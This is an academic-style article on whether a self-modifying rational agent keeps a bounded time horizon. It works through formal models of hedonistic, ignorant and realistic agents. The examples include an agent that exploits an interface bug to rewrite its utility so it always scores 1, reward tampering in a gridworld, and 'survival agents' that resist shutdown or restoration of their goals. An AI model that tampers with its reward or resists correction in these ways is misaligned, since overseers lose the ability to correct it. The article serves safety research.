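# Whether a bounded time horizon survives self-modification in formal models of rational agents

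## Self-rewriting agents and the forms a time horizon can take

In the mathematical theory of rational agents, an agent is a rule for choosing actions, and theorists look for the rule that earns the highest expected score. The definition of the score must specify which times count as well as which outcomes. An agent's time horizon is the stretch of future that counts toward its score. The horizon is bounded if everything beyond some point has no weight, or so little that it rarely changes the agent's choice. Bounded horizons are common. Many chess programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, and theorists often give an agent a finite lifetime simply to keep the sum of its future rewards finite.

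Most of this theory treats the agent's rule as fixed, but the rule may not stay fixed if the agent is a program that can access the computer it runs on. Suppose a designer builds an agent to care about ten steps, and one of its possible actions is to edit its own program. After the edit, the modified agent, called the successor, acts from the next step on. Does the successor still care about ten steps?

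A small example shows how to tell whether self-modification has changed an agent's horizon. A machine gives the agent a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent may stop the machine for two steps to overhaul it, receiving nothing during those steps and 1 per step afterwards. With n steps left in the agent's horizon, the overhaul yields n − 2 and leaving the machine alone yields n/2, so the overhaul is better only when n is greater than 4. An agent with three steps left therefore leaves the machine alone. If its successor starts the overhaul at that point, the horizon has changed.

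### The agent and its environment

Such questions are usually studied in general reinforcement learning, which concerns agents that pursue reward or utility in environments of any kind. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set at each time step $t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which is what the agent observes. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far.

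A *policy* π gives the agent's next action for every possible history. A *belief* ρ gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action. A *utility function* u assigns each history a score between 0 and 1, so the agent receives one score per step as the history grows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the percept includes a reward, and the utility of a history is its latest reward.

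To add up the scores the agent uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. Write h for a history. The expected value of taking action a after h and following π from then on is

$$Q^{\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\right], \qquad V^{\pi}(h) = Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h)).$$

The value of a policy at a given history is the score of the coming step plus γ times the value of everything after it, averaged over the percepts the agent thinks possible. An optimal policy has the highest value at every history.

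Learning does not count as self-modification, because a policy covers every possible history. Everitt and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that revises its estimates as it goes, follows a single policy throughout, since that policy already fixes the response to each possible experience. A horizon that shifts with time does not count as self-modification either. An agent that always counts ten steps from the present can look as far as step 10 when it starts and step 17 when it reaches step 8 without rewriting itself.

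### Actions that rewrite the agent

To let the agent change itself, Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\; p_{t+1}).$$

The first part is a move in the world, and the second names the policy that will choose the next action. The initial policy therefore chooses only the first action, which installs the policy for step 2. That policy chooses the second action, which installs the policy for step 3, and so on. An agent that does not modify itself names its current policy.

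An action contains the name of a policy rather than the policy itself, because a policy is a function from histories to actions, and histories contain actions. If an action could contain any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. A name can be, for example, a string of program code that an interpreter turns into a policy, and some policies have no name.

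In a second version of the model, the action is a pair $(\check a_t, u_{t+1})$, where $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function the agent chooses for its successor. The successor then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. Choosing a utility function lets the agent change its behavior in any way that choosing a policy would, because every policy of an ordinary agent is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

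The model covers crude changes as well as clever ones. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer counts as having modified its policy. By design, the model lets the agent make any available modification at any time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses the same model for the same reason, because a guarantee that holds in the worst case also holds for agents with less power to modify themselves.

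Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function and the belief give the same values whether a history includes records of which policies or utility functions the agent installed or only the moves and percepts. They call this modification independence. It means that an edit neither adds nor subtracts utility by itself, and that the world does not react to it. Changing the horizon from ten steps to a thousand therefore matters to the agent only through some later move that the successor would make differently, such as starting the overhaul.

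The assumption excludes cases where operators notice an edit and respond to it, or where other agents can read the program. Everitt and colleagues defend it separately for the utility function and for the belief. They argue that a utility function that punished every self-modification would be an easy safeguard, but would also block useful edits, such as one that makes the program faster while leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. For the belief, they call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that percepts cannot depend on edits.

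### Time weights

The discount factor is one way to weigh the future among several. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use a more general notation, in which an agent at step k gives weight $d^k_t$ to the reward of step t. (Such a set of time weights is also called a discount function.) The value of a stream of rewards $r_k, r_{k+1}, \dots$ is then

$$\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t\, r_t .$$

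Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans. The table lists the main forms, each set as close to ten steps as the form allows, and shows what each kind of agent would do if its first chance to overhaul the machine came at step 8.

| Form | Weight $d^k_t$ | Reach from step 1 | Reach from step 8 | Overhaul at step 8? |
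|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date, m = 10 | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | to step 10 | to step 10 | no |
| Moving horizon, H = 10 | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | to step 10 | to step 17 | yes |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | $\gamma^{t-k}$ | about half the weight by step 7 | about half the weight by step 14 | yes |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | no limit | no limit | yes |

An agent with a fixed end date gives no weight to anything after step m, no matter when it evaluates its options. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a fixed end date to keep utilities finite, and remark of the time after m that "presumably the agent is then retired". A moving horizon always lies H steps ahead of the present. The two agents in the first rows of the table are indistinguishable at step 1 but disagree about the machine by step 8.

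Geometric discounting gives every future step some weight, so any figure for its horizon is a convention. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives two. The first is the number of steps needed to accumulate half of the total weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). The second, which he calls the quasi-horizon, is the total remaining weight divided by the weight of the present step, or 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95, these are about 14 and 20 steps, and Hutter says that such an agent will not plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

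By the second convention, a ten-step agent has γ = 0.9, although about 35 per cent of the weight lies beyond the tenth step. The horizon is bounded in practice because each step's score is capped at 1, so no score in the distant future can be large enough to offset the discounting. Everitt and colleagues note that everything from step t onward can change the total by at most $\gamma^{t-1}/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9, everything from step 51 onward is worth at most about 0.05, out of a possible total of 10.

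Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and then very slowly, and economists use them to describe human impatience. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) give an example in which the agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday it looks ahead to a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, values them at 8 and 10, and prefers to wait. On Tuesday the same options are worth 16 and 15, and it takes the 16. This is not strictly a bounded horizon, because the weights add up to infinity, so those after any given step always outweigh those before it. Lattimore and Hutter mention a variant that raises the denominator to a power β greater than 1, which makes the sum finite.

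A horizon can also grow on a schedule. If the reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the weight remaining at step k falls within the next k steps, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this rather natural, since a person of age k seldom plans for more than about the next k years. The horizon grows without any self-modification, but an observer of the agent's behaviour alone might well suspect that it had modified itself.

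### Where an agent keeps its horizon

Two agents can both look ten steps ahead but have that limit set in different parts of their design. The limit's location determines how an edit can affect the horizon.

A time horizon is most explicit when it is a set of time weights separate from the agent's other components. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defines an agent by a list of components that includes a utility function u and a discount function w. For a reinforcement learner, he sets w to 1 up to a constant m and to 0 after it. He applies w to the delay from the present, so the horizon moves forward with time, although the formula resembles one for a fixed end date. Lattimore and Hutter consider separate weights useful in practice because they let whoever controls the agent directly adjust its myopia, meaning its disregard for everything but the near future.

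A horizon can also be built into the utility function, which then scores histories as before up to length m and gives 0 to every longer one. This works because a history's length serves as the date. A moving horizon can't be built in this way. The function gives a history the same score whenever the agent consults it, so it can't represent "ten steps from now", and an agent could imitate a moving horizon only by rewriting the function with a new date at every step. An environment that stops giving rewards can have a similar effect to a horizon in the utility function. Lattimore and Hutter report the view that time preferences can be built entirely into the environment, which would make separate weights unnecessary.

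The third place a time horizon can appear is the depth of planning. Hutter describes how programs for games like chess keep the tree of possibilities small by stopping their search after a fixed number of moves and using a heuristic score of the position reached in place of the rest of the game. The program's goal is still to win, perhaps forty moves later, so the cut-off limits only how far ahead it calculates. A deeper search would serve that goal better, and Hutter observes that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. An agent whose time weights end after ten steps would gain nothing from searching beyond them. The two may behave alike as long as neither can edit itself, but if both can, the game program has a reason to extend its horizon that the other agent lacks.

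In the 2016 model, the agent cannot rewrite the discount factor γ. An action installs a policy or a utility function, while γ is part of the formula the agent uses to value both. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss changes of horizon, but their definitions allow two ways to represent one.

The first way is to change the policy. The agent can install the policy that is best for an agent with a different factor γ′, provided that policy has a name, and its successor will then behave as that more patient or less patient agent would. The second way is to change the utility function, most simply by adding, moving or deleting an end date. The agent can also rescale its scores. If the new function multiplies the old score of a history of length n by $(\gamma'/\gamma)^n$, the successor's sum is exactly what it would be if its factor were γ′. This works for histories of any length when γ′ is smaller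 than γ. When γ′ is larger, the multiplier grows with n and eventually pushes scores above the cap of 1. The agent can therefore imitate a larger factor only up to some finite date, and it must shrink all the scores first to stay under the cap.

Hibbard comes closer to treating the horizon as editable, since he mentions an agent that might modify its "utility function or temporal discount". In his proof, though, γ is also a constant, and the agent again selects a policy. More recent work doesn't treat time weights as a separate component either. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: its space of hypotheses, its learning algorithm, the layer that accepts or rejects edits, its memory, and its reward or utility interface. A horizon would have to belong to one of these, most plausibly the utility interface or the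 layer that judges edits.

### Omohundro's argument

The best-known reason to expect a time horizon to survive self-modification is a general argument about goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claims that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He sets out the steps of the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper.

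A system picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. These include changes to its own software, which matter more than most actions because they affect everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm permanently helps the present goal, but a change that subtly alters the goal will make the system behave badly from then on, judged by its current goal. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. A system decides whether to make such a change while it still has its old goal, so it will decide against the new one. He also doesn't think barriers to self-editing would make much difference, because a system that expects to gain from a change can build a proxy agent to do what it cannot do itself.

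He allows three exceptions. A utility function may refer to its own stored representation, so that the system satisfies it by changing that representation. Storing the function may take enough resources that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. And a system may gain in a conflict by visibly adopting a taste for retaliation, which deters its opponents. The second exception bears on bounded horizons, because an agent has no use for the part of its utility function that scores steps of zero weight. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the third exception to an agent whose preferences shift over time. Such an agent relates to its later selves somewhat as it does to other agents, and may alter its own utility function to bring them into line.

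Omohundro discusses goals and utility functions but not time weights, so his argument covers a horizon only if the horizon is part of the standard the agent judges by. A search depth is not part of that standard. The argument also requires an agent that judges an edit by its present goals and foresees what the edit will do. Everitt and colleagues show that whether an agent does this depends on its value function. A *hedonistic* value function scores the future by the utility function the agent will have then. An *ignorant* one uses the present utility function but is calculated as if the present policy will go on acting. Only a *realistic* one combines the present utility function with a correct forecast of the successor's actions.

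The argument's strength also depends on how much of the future the agent counts. Omohundro says a bad edit is ruinous because it spoils the system's whole future. An agent with end date 10 that makes a bad edit at step 8 can lose at most 2, the maximum total score for steps 9 and 10.

### What can become of a horizon

The horizon is *kept* if, in every situation that actually arises, the successor makes a choice that the original time weights also rank highest. A horizon is *reflectively stable* if the agent keeps it whenever it has the choice. The meaning of keeping a horizon is clear for a fixed end date but ambiguous for a moving horizon, as the machine example shows. At step 1 the agent counts steps 1 to 10, and by that count an overhaul at step 8 is a mistake, because it brings 1 while leaving the machine alone brings 1.5. Yet if the agent is left unedited, it will start the overhaul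 when it reaches step 8. It cannot keep both the rule "ten steps from now" and the plan it made at step 1, so a moving horizon is not time-consistent.

The horizon is *lengthened* if the successor gives weight to steps that the original ignored, or gives late steps relatively more weight than the original did. For example, an agent's horizon has been lengthened if its end date is 10 and its successor overhauls the machine at step 8.

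The time horizon is *replaced* if the successor's weights have a different form. For example, the agent of Miller and Yampolskiy can rewrite its utility function on Monday so that the successor divides a payment by one plus the days until it arrives plus the days since the edit. On Tuesday the successor values 16 paid immediately at 8 and 30 paid on Wednesday at 10, as the agent did on Monday, so it waits for the 30. Unlike the old weights, the successor's weights depend on the date of the edit.

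The last possibility is that the agent is *indifferent* to whether its horizon survives. An edit that preserves the horizon and one that destroys it may have the same value for the agent, either because it does not foresee what the edits will do or because their effects differ only at times to which it gives no weight. Its optimal policies then include some that preserve the horizon and some that destroy it, so the successor's horizon depends on how the agent breaks ties.

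## Agents that reward themselves for changing, and agents that do not see the change

An agent's reasons for keeping or changing its horizon depend on which utility function it uses to judge the edit. A hedonistic agent uses $u_{t+1}$, the function that its action at step t installs. Everitt and colleagues define the value of that action as

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(ha_t) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\,u_{t+1}(ha_te) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(ha_te)\,\right].$$

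This is the ordinary value formula, except that the utility function is no longer fixed, so the action determines which utility function will score its result.

Let u′ be the utility function that assigns 1 to every history. By Theorem 14 of the same paper, a policy that installs u′ at every step has the maximum hedonistic value after any history, whatever actions it takes in the world. No utility function can assign more than 1 to a step, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy that installs u′ gets 1 at every step, so it reaches this maximum.

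Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good chess moves, but it discovers a bug in the interface that lets it submit a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, it has nothing to gain from playing well and only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

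The incentive remains even if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will act. The formula above assumes that the present policy π will choose all later actions, which is wrong if the agent installs a successor that acts differently. Everitt and colleagues note that a version with correct predictions gives an equivalent theorem. A successor that has u′ already scores 1 whatever it does, so it cannot gain by switching to another utility function.

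### What happens to an end date

The effect on a horizon follows from these definitions. Suppose that the agent's end date, m = 10, is part of its utility function, which gives 0 to every history longer than ten steps, and let γ = 0.99. Without an edit, the most that the agent can collect from step 1 onward is

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 9.56.$$

If it installs u′, it collects 100. Very little of this gain comes from the first ten steps, since an agent already certain to score 1 at each of them would still gain about 90 by deleting the end date. The incentive also gets stronger as the date approaches. At step 8 the agent can collect at most 2.97 more under the old function, and from step 11 it can collect nothing, while u′ is worth 100 at every step.

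Other functions can work as well as u′. The agent only needs the function in force to assign 1 to the step just completed, and it can install a new function at every step. An optimal policy may therefore leave the end date in place for a while, but not beyond step 11, when the newly installed function must assign 1 to a history of eleven steps.

The successor with u′ has a longer horizon in the sense that it gives the maximum score to steps the original ignored, but it may not act like an agent with a longer horizon. In the machine example, such an agent would normally start the overhaul at step 8. The successor with u′ has no reason to touch the machine, because it scores 1 whether the machine is running, stopped or broken.

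An end date outside the utility function survives the switch to u′. If the agent's time weights are 1 up to step 10 and 0 afterwards, and it cannot edit them, installing u′ raises its total only to 10. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study such a model in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent adds up its rewards over an episode of fixed length. It can rewrite the function that computes those rewards, which can increase the reward at each step but not the number of steps.

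### Does a short horizon remove the incentive?

Most of the gain in the example lies far in the future, but even an agent that counts only the next evaluation would want the change. Its value for an action is the expected score $u_{t+1}(ha_te)$, and the action itself supplies $u_{t+1}$. If the machine would have given the agent 0.5, installing u′ raises its score to 1 at once.

This depends on the new function scoring the same step in which the agent installs it, as it does in the definition used here. If the old function still scored that step, an agent that counted only one evaluation would gain nothing from the switch, and an agent that counted two would gain only on the second.

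Whether the switch is worthwhile also depends on how long the rewriting takes. Suppose the agent must spend two steps finding the bug, earning nothing meanwhile, before it can score 1 per step. The arithmetic is then the same as for the overhaul, so the switch is worthwhile only if more than four steps are left in the agent's time weights. For a geometric agent, it is worthwhile only if γ² exceeds 0.5, which means γ must be above about 0.71. A short horizon can thus deter a rewrite that is slow or forfeits reward, if the limit is in the time weights. An end date inside the utility function does not deter the rewrite, because the hedonistic agent values the later steps by a new function that no longer contains that date.

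### If the agent could also rewrite its discount factor

Suppose, contrary to the 2016 model, that an action could install a new discount factor γ′ along with a new utility function, and that the agent judged the result hedonistically, using the factor it would have afterwards. With u′ installed, the value would be 1/(1 − γ′), which is 2 for a factor of 0.5, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. The agent would therefore raise its factor as far as it could. If it could choose any number below 1, it would have no best choice, because some higher factor would always give a higher value.

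The agent would raise γ even if it could not change its utility function. Scores are never negative, so giving later steps more weight can't reduce the sum, and it increases the sum if any later step has a positive score.

The result depends on the overall size of the weights, which makes no difference to an agent whose weights are fixed. An agent that can choose its weights, and judges each set by its own total, will favour the set with the largest total. We can remove this bias by multiplying the sum by 1 − γ, which normalises it to a weighted average of the scores with a maximum of 1 for every γ. An agent that has installed u′ then gains nothing from a longer horizon.

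Normalisation does not make the horizon safe if the agent can rewrite γ alone, because the agent can raise its weighted average by choosing a γ that gives more weight to the steps where it expects high rewards. Leaving the machine alone gives an average of 0.5 for any γ. The overhaul gives γ², which is 0.25 when γ is 0.5 and 0.98 when γ is 0.99. An agent that starts with a γ of 0.5 would therefore do best to raise it to 0.99 and start the overhaul. If the machine instead gave a reward of 1 on the next step and nothing after that, the average would be 1 − γ, and the agent would do best with the shortest horizon available.

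### Survival agents

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent that has installed u′ will, in the worst case, care only about surviving to keep receiving its new scores. They call this a survival agent and warn that it could be hard to stop, comparing it with computer viruses, which they regard as very simple survival agents. They say the agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open the exact conditions for each outcome.

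Since u′ gives 1 to every history, including those in which the agent is switched off, on a literal reading the agent loses nothing by being shut down. It has a reason to resist if a shutdown would end the series of scores, or if someone might restore the old utility function. The 2016 model excludes the second possibility, because in it only the agent can modify itself.

If a shutdown does end the scores, an agent that deletes its end date has a lot to lose from being shut down. An agent that still has its end date of 10 expects nothing after step 10, so it loses nothing if its operators switch it off then. With u′ and γ = 0.99, the agent expects 100 at step 11 and would lose all of it if switched off then. It would lose about 60 even if the shutdown were fifty steps away.

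An agent with a bounded horizon can still act to preserve itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent whose utility is 1 as long as its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and which counts utility only over a fixed number of steps ahead. They compare it with a reward-seeking agent that has the same moving horizon and can use a "delusion box", which lets it overwrite its own observations, including the reward. In the special case they analyse, the only danger is that the environment replaces the agent with a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1 and from then on can lose reward only by being replaced. If both agents fully know their environment, they behave identically.

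The reward-seeking agent here corrupts its inputs rather than its utility function, and it keeps its horizon. When it protects its program, it also protects the rule that it counts only a limited number of steps ahead. Because the horizon moves forward with time, the agent always has a reason to survive longer. If its time weights had a fixed end date, that motive would end on that date.

### Agents that do not see the change

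An ignorant agent has no wish to change its horizon, and no wish to keep it either. It judges the future by its present utility function $u_t$, but assumes that its present policy π will choose every later action:

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\,u_t(ha_ke) + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha_ke)\,\right].$$

The successor that the agent installs does not appear in this calculation. By Theorem 15 of Everitt and colleagues, two policies have equal ignorant values if they are identical except that, after one particular history, they make the same move in the world but install different successors. Because of modification independence, the next percept has the same probabilities in both cases, the utility function gives it the same score, and the agent predicts the same later moves, so the corresponding terms in the two sums are equal.

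An ignorant agent with an end date of 10 therefore assigns the same value to installing a successor with an end date of 10, one with an end date of 1,000, or one that acts at random. Suppose the agent begins the overhaul at step 1, with γ close enough to 1 to ignore. It expects 8 from the ten steps. If it also installs a successor that never restarts the machine, it still expects 8 but will receive nothing. Everitt and colleagues describe such self-damage as the main risk for ignorant agents.

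Whether the horizon lasts then depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it picks at random among the available edits, and 1 per cent of them alter the horizon, the chance that the horizon survives a hundred choices is about 37 per cent. The agent would avoid this risk if it followed the rule of changing nothing unless the change is strictly better. Hibbard's proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* assumes this rule, and Everitt and colleagues observe that his result holds for ignorant agents too. An ignorant agent that follows the rule therefore keeps its horizon, even though it doesn't know that an edit could alter it.

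The rule fails when an edit comes with a useful move. Theorem 15 compares edits that accompany the same move in the world, and the formal model lets the agent combine any move with any edit. Physical agents may not have that freedom. For example, a rover's shortest route may run over a rock, with an impact that will damage the memory storing its end date. An ignorant rover takes the route because it sees that the route is strictly better and does not see the damage. It loses its horizon by accident, but anyone who knows about the rock could predict this.

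### Which designs lead to which kind of agent

Everitt and colleagues expect designers who neglect self-modification to build one or the other of these agents. They associate the hedonistic kind with reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to obtain high reward at each step. If the agent can change what produces the reward, it then tries to obtain the changed reward. They trace the ignorant kind to designs in which the agent stands outside its world and its actions can never affect the agent itself. The standard example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so it cannot appear in any of them. Even an agent whose model of the world includes itself could choose its actions by the ignorant formula.

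Ignorance leads to a better result in the 2019 model, where agents move through a grid collecting rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. One square represents a user who corrects the mistake when the agent passes, and other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. A standard reward-seeking agent changes the settings so that both objects earn a reward, then collects both. Another agent judges outcomes by its current reward function and, like an ignorant agent, plans as if it would control all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues find that this agent neither tampers with the settings nor avoids the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

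An ignorant agent therefore lets its operators move the end date of its horizon earlier or later. This is useful if they originally set the wrong date, but dangerous if the change is a mistake. The same paper reports analyses suggesting that common learning algorithms may differ in how they treat later changes to the agent. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that the best actions will follow, may naturally ignore these changes. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally take them into account.

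### Heinisch's three agents

Anja Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012) had already compared agents whose utility functions can change. It replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function, pictured as a screen that might display different goals at different times. Agent 1 pursues the goals currently displayed and acts as if it will always pursue them, much like an ignorant agent. Agent 2 anticipates changes and tries to do well at each step by the goals displayed at that step, much like a hedonistic agent. Agent 3 judges everything by the goals displayed when it reaches its time horizon. If the goals change between steps 10 and 20, moving Agent 3's horizon from step 10 to step 20 changes the goals it judges by as well as the number of steps.

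*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, which Heinisch used to test the agents. The agent is offered maximal utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action at every later step. Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if the maximal utility it would get later outweighs the loss measured by its present goals. Agent 1 sees almost no difference between the two futures, and its choice depends on whether its utility function takes into account what the screen shows. Under modification independence it does not, so the two options tie, as in Theorem 15.

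Heinisch expected Agent 2's choice to depend heavily on how many steps remain. In her version, the agent's present goals still count when it chooses, so the benefit comes later. A short horizon therefore gives some protection, which it does not under the 2016 definition.

She rejected Agent 1 because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take. A reader's example in the comments on her post shows how this can lead to a worse outcome. An agent chooses A or B twice, and by its present goals AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the choices, a program will swap the agent's values for AA and AB. Agent 1 chooses A, expecting 10, but its later self then chooses B, which yields −1 by the original goals. An agent that foresaw the swap would choose B both times and get 1.

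Heinisch also rejected Agent 3, because it would take every opportunity to give itself maximal utility. That left Agent 2, and she asked readers to point out its flaws. One objected that Agent 2 would also rewrite its goals to something easy, and she agreed that it would probably accept the gambit. Agent 2 was thus close to the hedonistic type, which Everitt and colleagues later identified as having the most problematic failures. Another reader proposed an "Agent 4", which predicts the choices of its changed successor but judges them by its present utility function, as a realistic agent does. Agent 4 would therefore refuse the gambit.

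## Why an agent that judges changes by its present goals keeps its horizon

A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function, as an ignorant agent does, but it predicts the actions that its changed successor will really take. Everitt and colleagues define the value of its action at step k, after a history h, as

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\,u_t(ha_ke) + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(ha_ke)\,\right].$$

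The action $a_k$ names the next policy, $\pi_{k+1}$, and the formula uses that policy to value everything after the coming step. The ignorant formula is identical except that it uses the present policy π instead. Since $\pi_{k+1}$ chooses the next action, which installs $\pi_{k+2}$, the calculation accounts for all the agent's later edits. The utility function remains $u_t$ throughout, even for steps when a successor will use a different one.

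A realistic agent that begins the overhaul would not install a successor that never restarts the machine, because it foresees that the total would then be 0. A realistic chess-playing agent also leaves its utility function alone, even if it finds the bug in the interface. It foresees that a successor whose utility function always returns 1 would have no reason to prefer good moves and would win fewer games.

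### Theorem 16

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the expected total of its first utility function, $u_1$, over what really happens. The realistic value function calculates the same quantity, so they call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They still have to prove that the later policies also choose well, because the initial policy $\pi_1$ chooses only the first action.

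Theorem 16 rests on two stated assumptions. The belief and the first utility function must be modification-independent, and $\pi_1$ must be optimal for the realistic value function. The conclusion is that, for every history h the agent reaches at any step t,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

The policy in use at step $t$ makes choices that are as good, measured by $u_1$, as those the original policy would have made in the same situation.

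The proof is by induction. At step 1, $\pi_1$ is in charge, and it is optimal by assumption. Now suppose that $\pi_t$ chooses optimally at step t, making the move $\check a_t$ and installing $\pi_{t+1}$. Suppose also that $\pi_{t+1}$ would make a bad choice after one of the percepts that could come next, e′. The agent could have made the same move and installed $\pi_1$ instead. Because of modification independence, this alternative has the same score at the coming step and the same probabilities for the next percept. After every percept $\pi_1$ does at least as well as $\pi_{t+1}$, and after e′ it does strictly better. Everitt and colleagues define beliefs so that every percept has some positive probability, which means that

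$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h(\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})) < Q_1^{\text{re}}(h(\check a_t, \pi_1)).$$

But then $\pi_t$ did not choose optimally at step t, which contradicts the first supposition. So $\pi_{t+1}$ must choose optimally after every percept that can follow, and the same argument applies to $\pi_{t+2}$ and every later policy.

The comparison requires $\pi_1$ to have a name, since otherwise no action could install it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a designer can always add a name for an optimal policy. The comparison also requires the agent to know what each of its actions does to its own program, which they assume throughout. They regard a theory of agents that must learn these effects as an important next step.

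In this model, every policy that edits itself has a counterpart that makes the same moves in the world without edits, and the two have equal value. A realistic agent that can install any policy therefore does no better than the best agent that can't edit itself. Real agents may gain from edits because their calculations take time and memory, so a realistic chess program would accept an edit that made its search deeper. Hibbard likewise expects that an agent may modify its physical implementation to increase its computing resources.

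### What the theorem preserves

The theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches. The agent could therefore install a successor that would act badly in situations that never arise, without lowering the agent's expected utility. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 always takes a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one. Its successor could do the same but contain an instruction to behave like an agent with γ = 0.99 if it ever waits. Since the successor never waits, the instruction never runs. But if a faulty motor made it wait once, it would act as if γ = 0.99 from then on.

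Even on the histories that do occur, the theorem guarantees the quality of the agent's choices, not that its program stays the same. The successor could be a list of moves, one for each history, with no utility function or discount factor. It could also choose a different move from the original, provided the two moves have equal value by $u_1$. An engineer who compared the two programs might therefore conclude that the horizon was gone, even though no choice had become worse by $u_1$.

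Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it gives a high reward without a win.

### A successor with a different discount factor

A successor that acts as if its discount factor were γ′ is a policy, so the theorem applies to it. The agent will not install that successor if, on at least one history the agent can reach, the successor would make a choice that is worse by the agent's current discount factor.

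Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.6 now or 0.9 one step later. With γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.45, so the agent takes the 0.6. A successor with γ = 0.9 values the delayed reward at 0.81 and waits. The present agent still values the delayed reward at 0.45, which is 0.15 less than the value of taking the 0.6 now. The table shows how the agent with γ = 0.5 judges several possible successors.

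| Successor's factor | Successor's value for waiting | Successor's choice | Worth to the present agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | takes 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | takes 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | takes 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | waits for 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | waits for 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

These values apply at the step where the choice arises. The agent has to install the successor at least one step earlier, and one step earlier both options are worth half as much, 0.3 and 0.225. The agent still prefers the first, because geometric discounting shrinks both by the same proportion. Other time weights can reverse the preference as the choice approaches, which may give the agent a reason to restrict its successor's choices.

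The other kinds of agent would judge the change from 0.5 to 0.9 differently. An ignorant agent would expect 0.6 with or without the change. A hedonistic agent that could choose its own factor would value the change at 0.81, as its successor would, and would make it.

As the table shows, the loss depends on whether the successor chooses differently, not on how far its factor has moved. If this were the only choice the agent ever faced, any factor below two thirds would serve equally well, and a realistic agent might drift from 0.5 to 0.6 without losing anything. More varied choices leave less room for drift. Agents with factors γ < γ′ choose differently between x now and y one step later whenever x/y lies between γ and γ′. For example, an agent with factor 0.5 that might be offered 0.55 now or 1 on the next step would lose 0.05 if its successor had a factor of 0.6. If any such offer can arise,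 only a successor that behaves as if its factor were 0.5 avoids loss.

A patient agent refuses to become impatient for the same reason. With γ = 0.9, it values waiting at 0.81, but a successor with γ = 0.5 would take the 0.6 instead, a loss of 0.21 by the patient agent's present goals. So the theorem gives no general reason to expect horizons to lengthen, and an agent that chooses perfectly will keep a short horizon as reliably as a long one.

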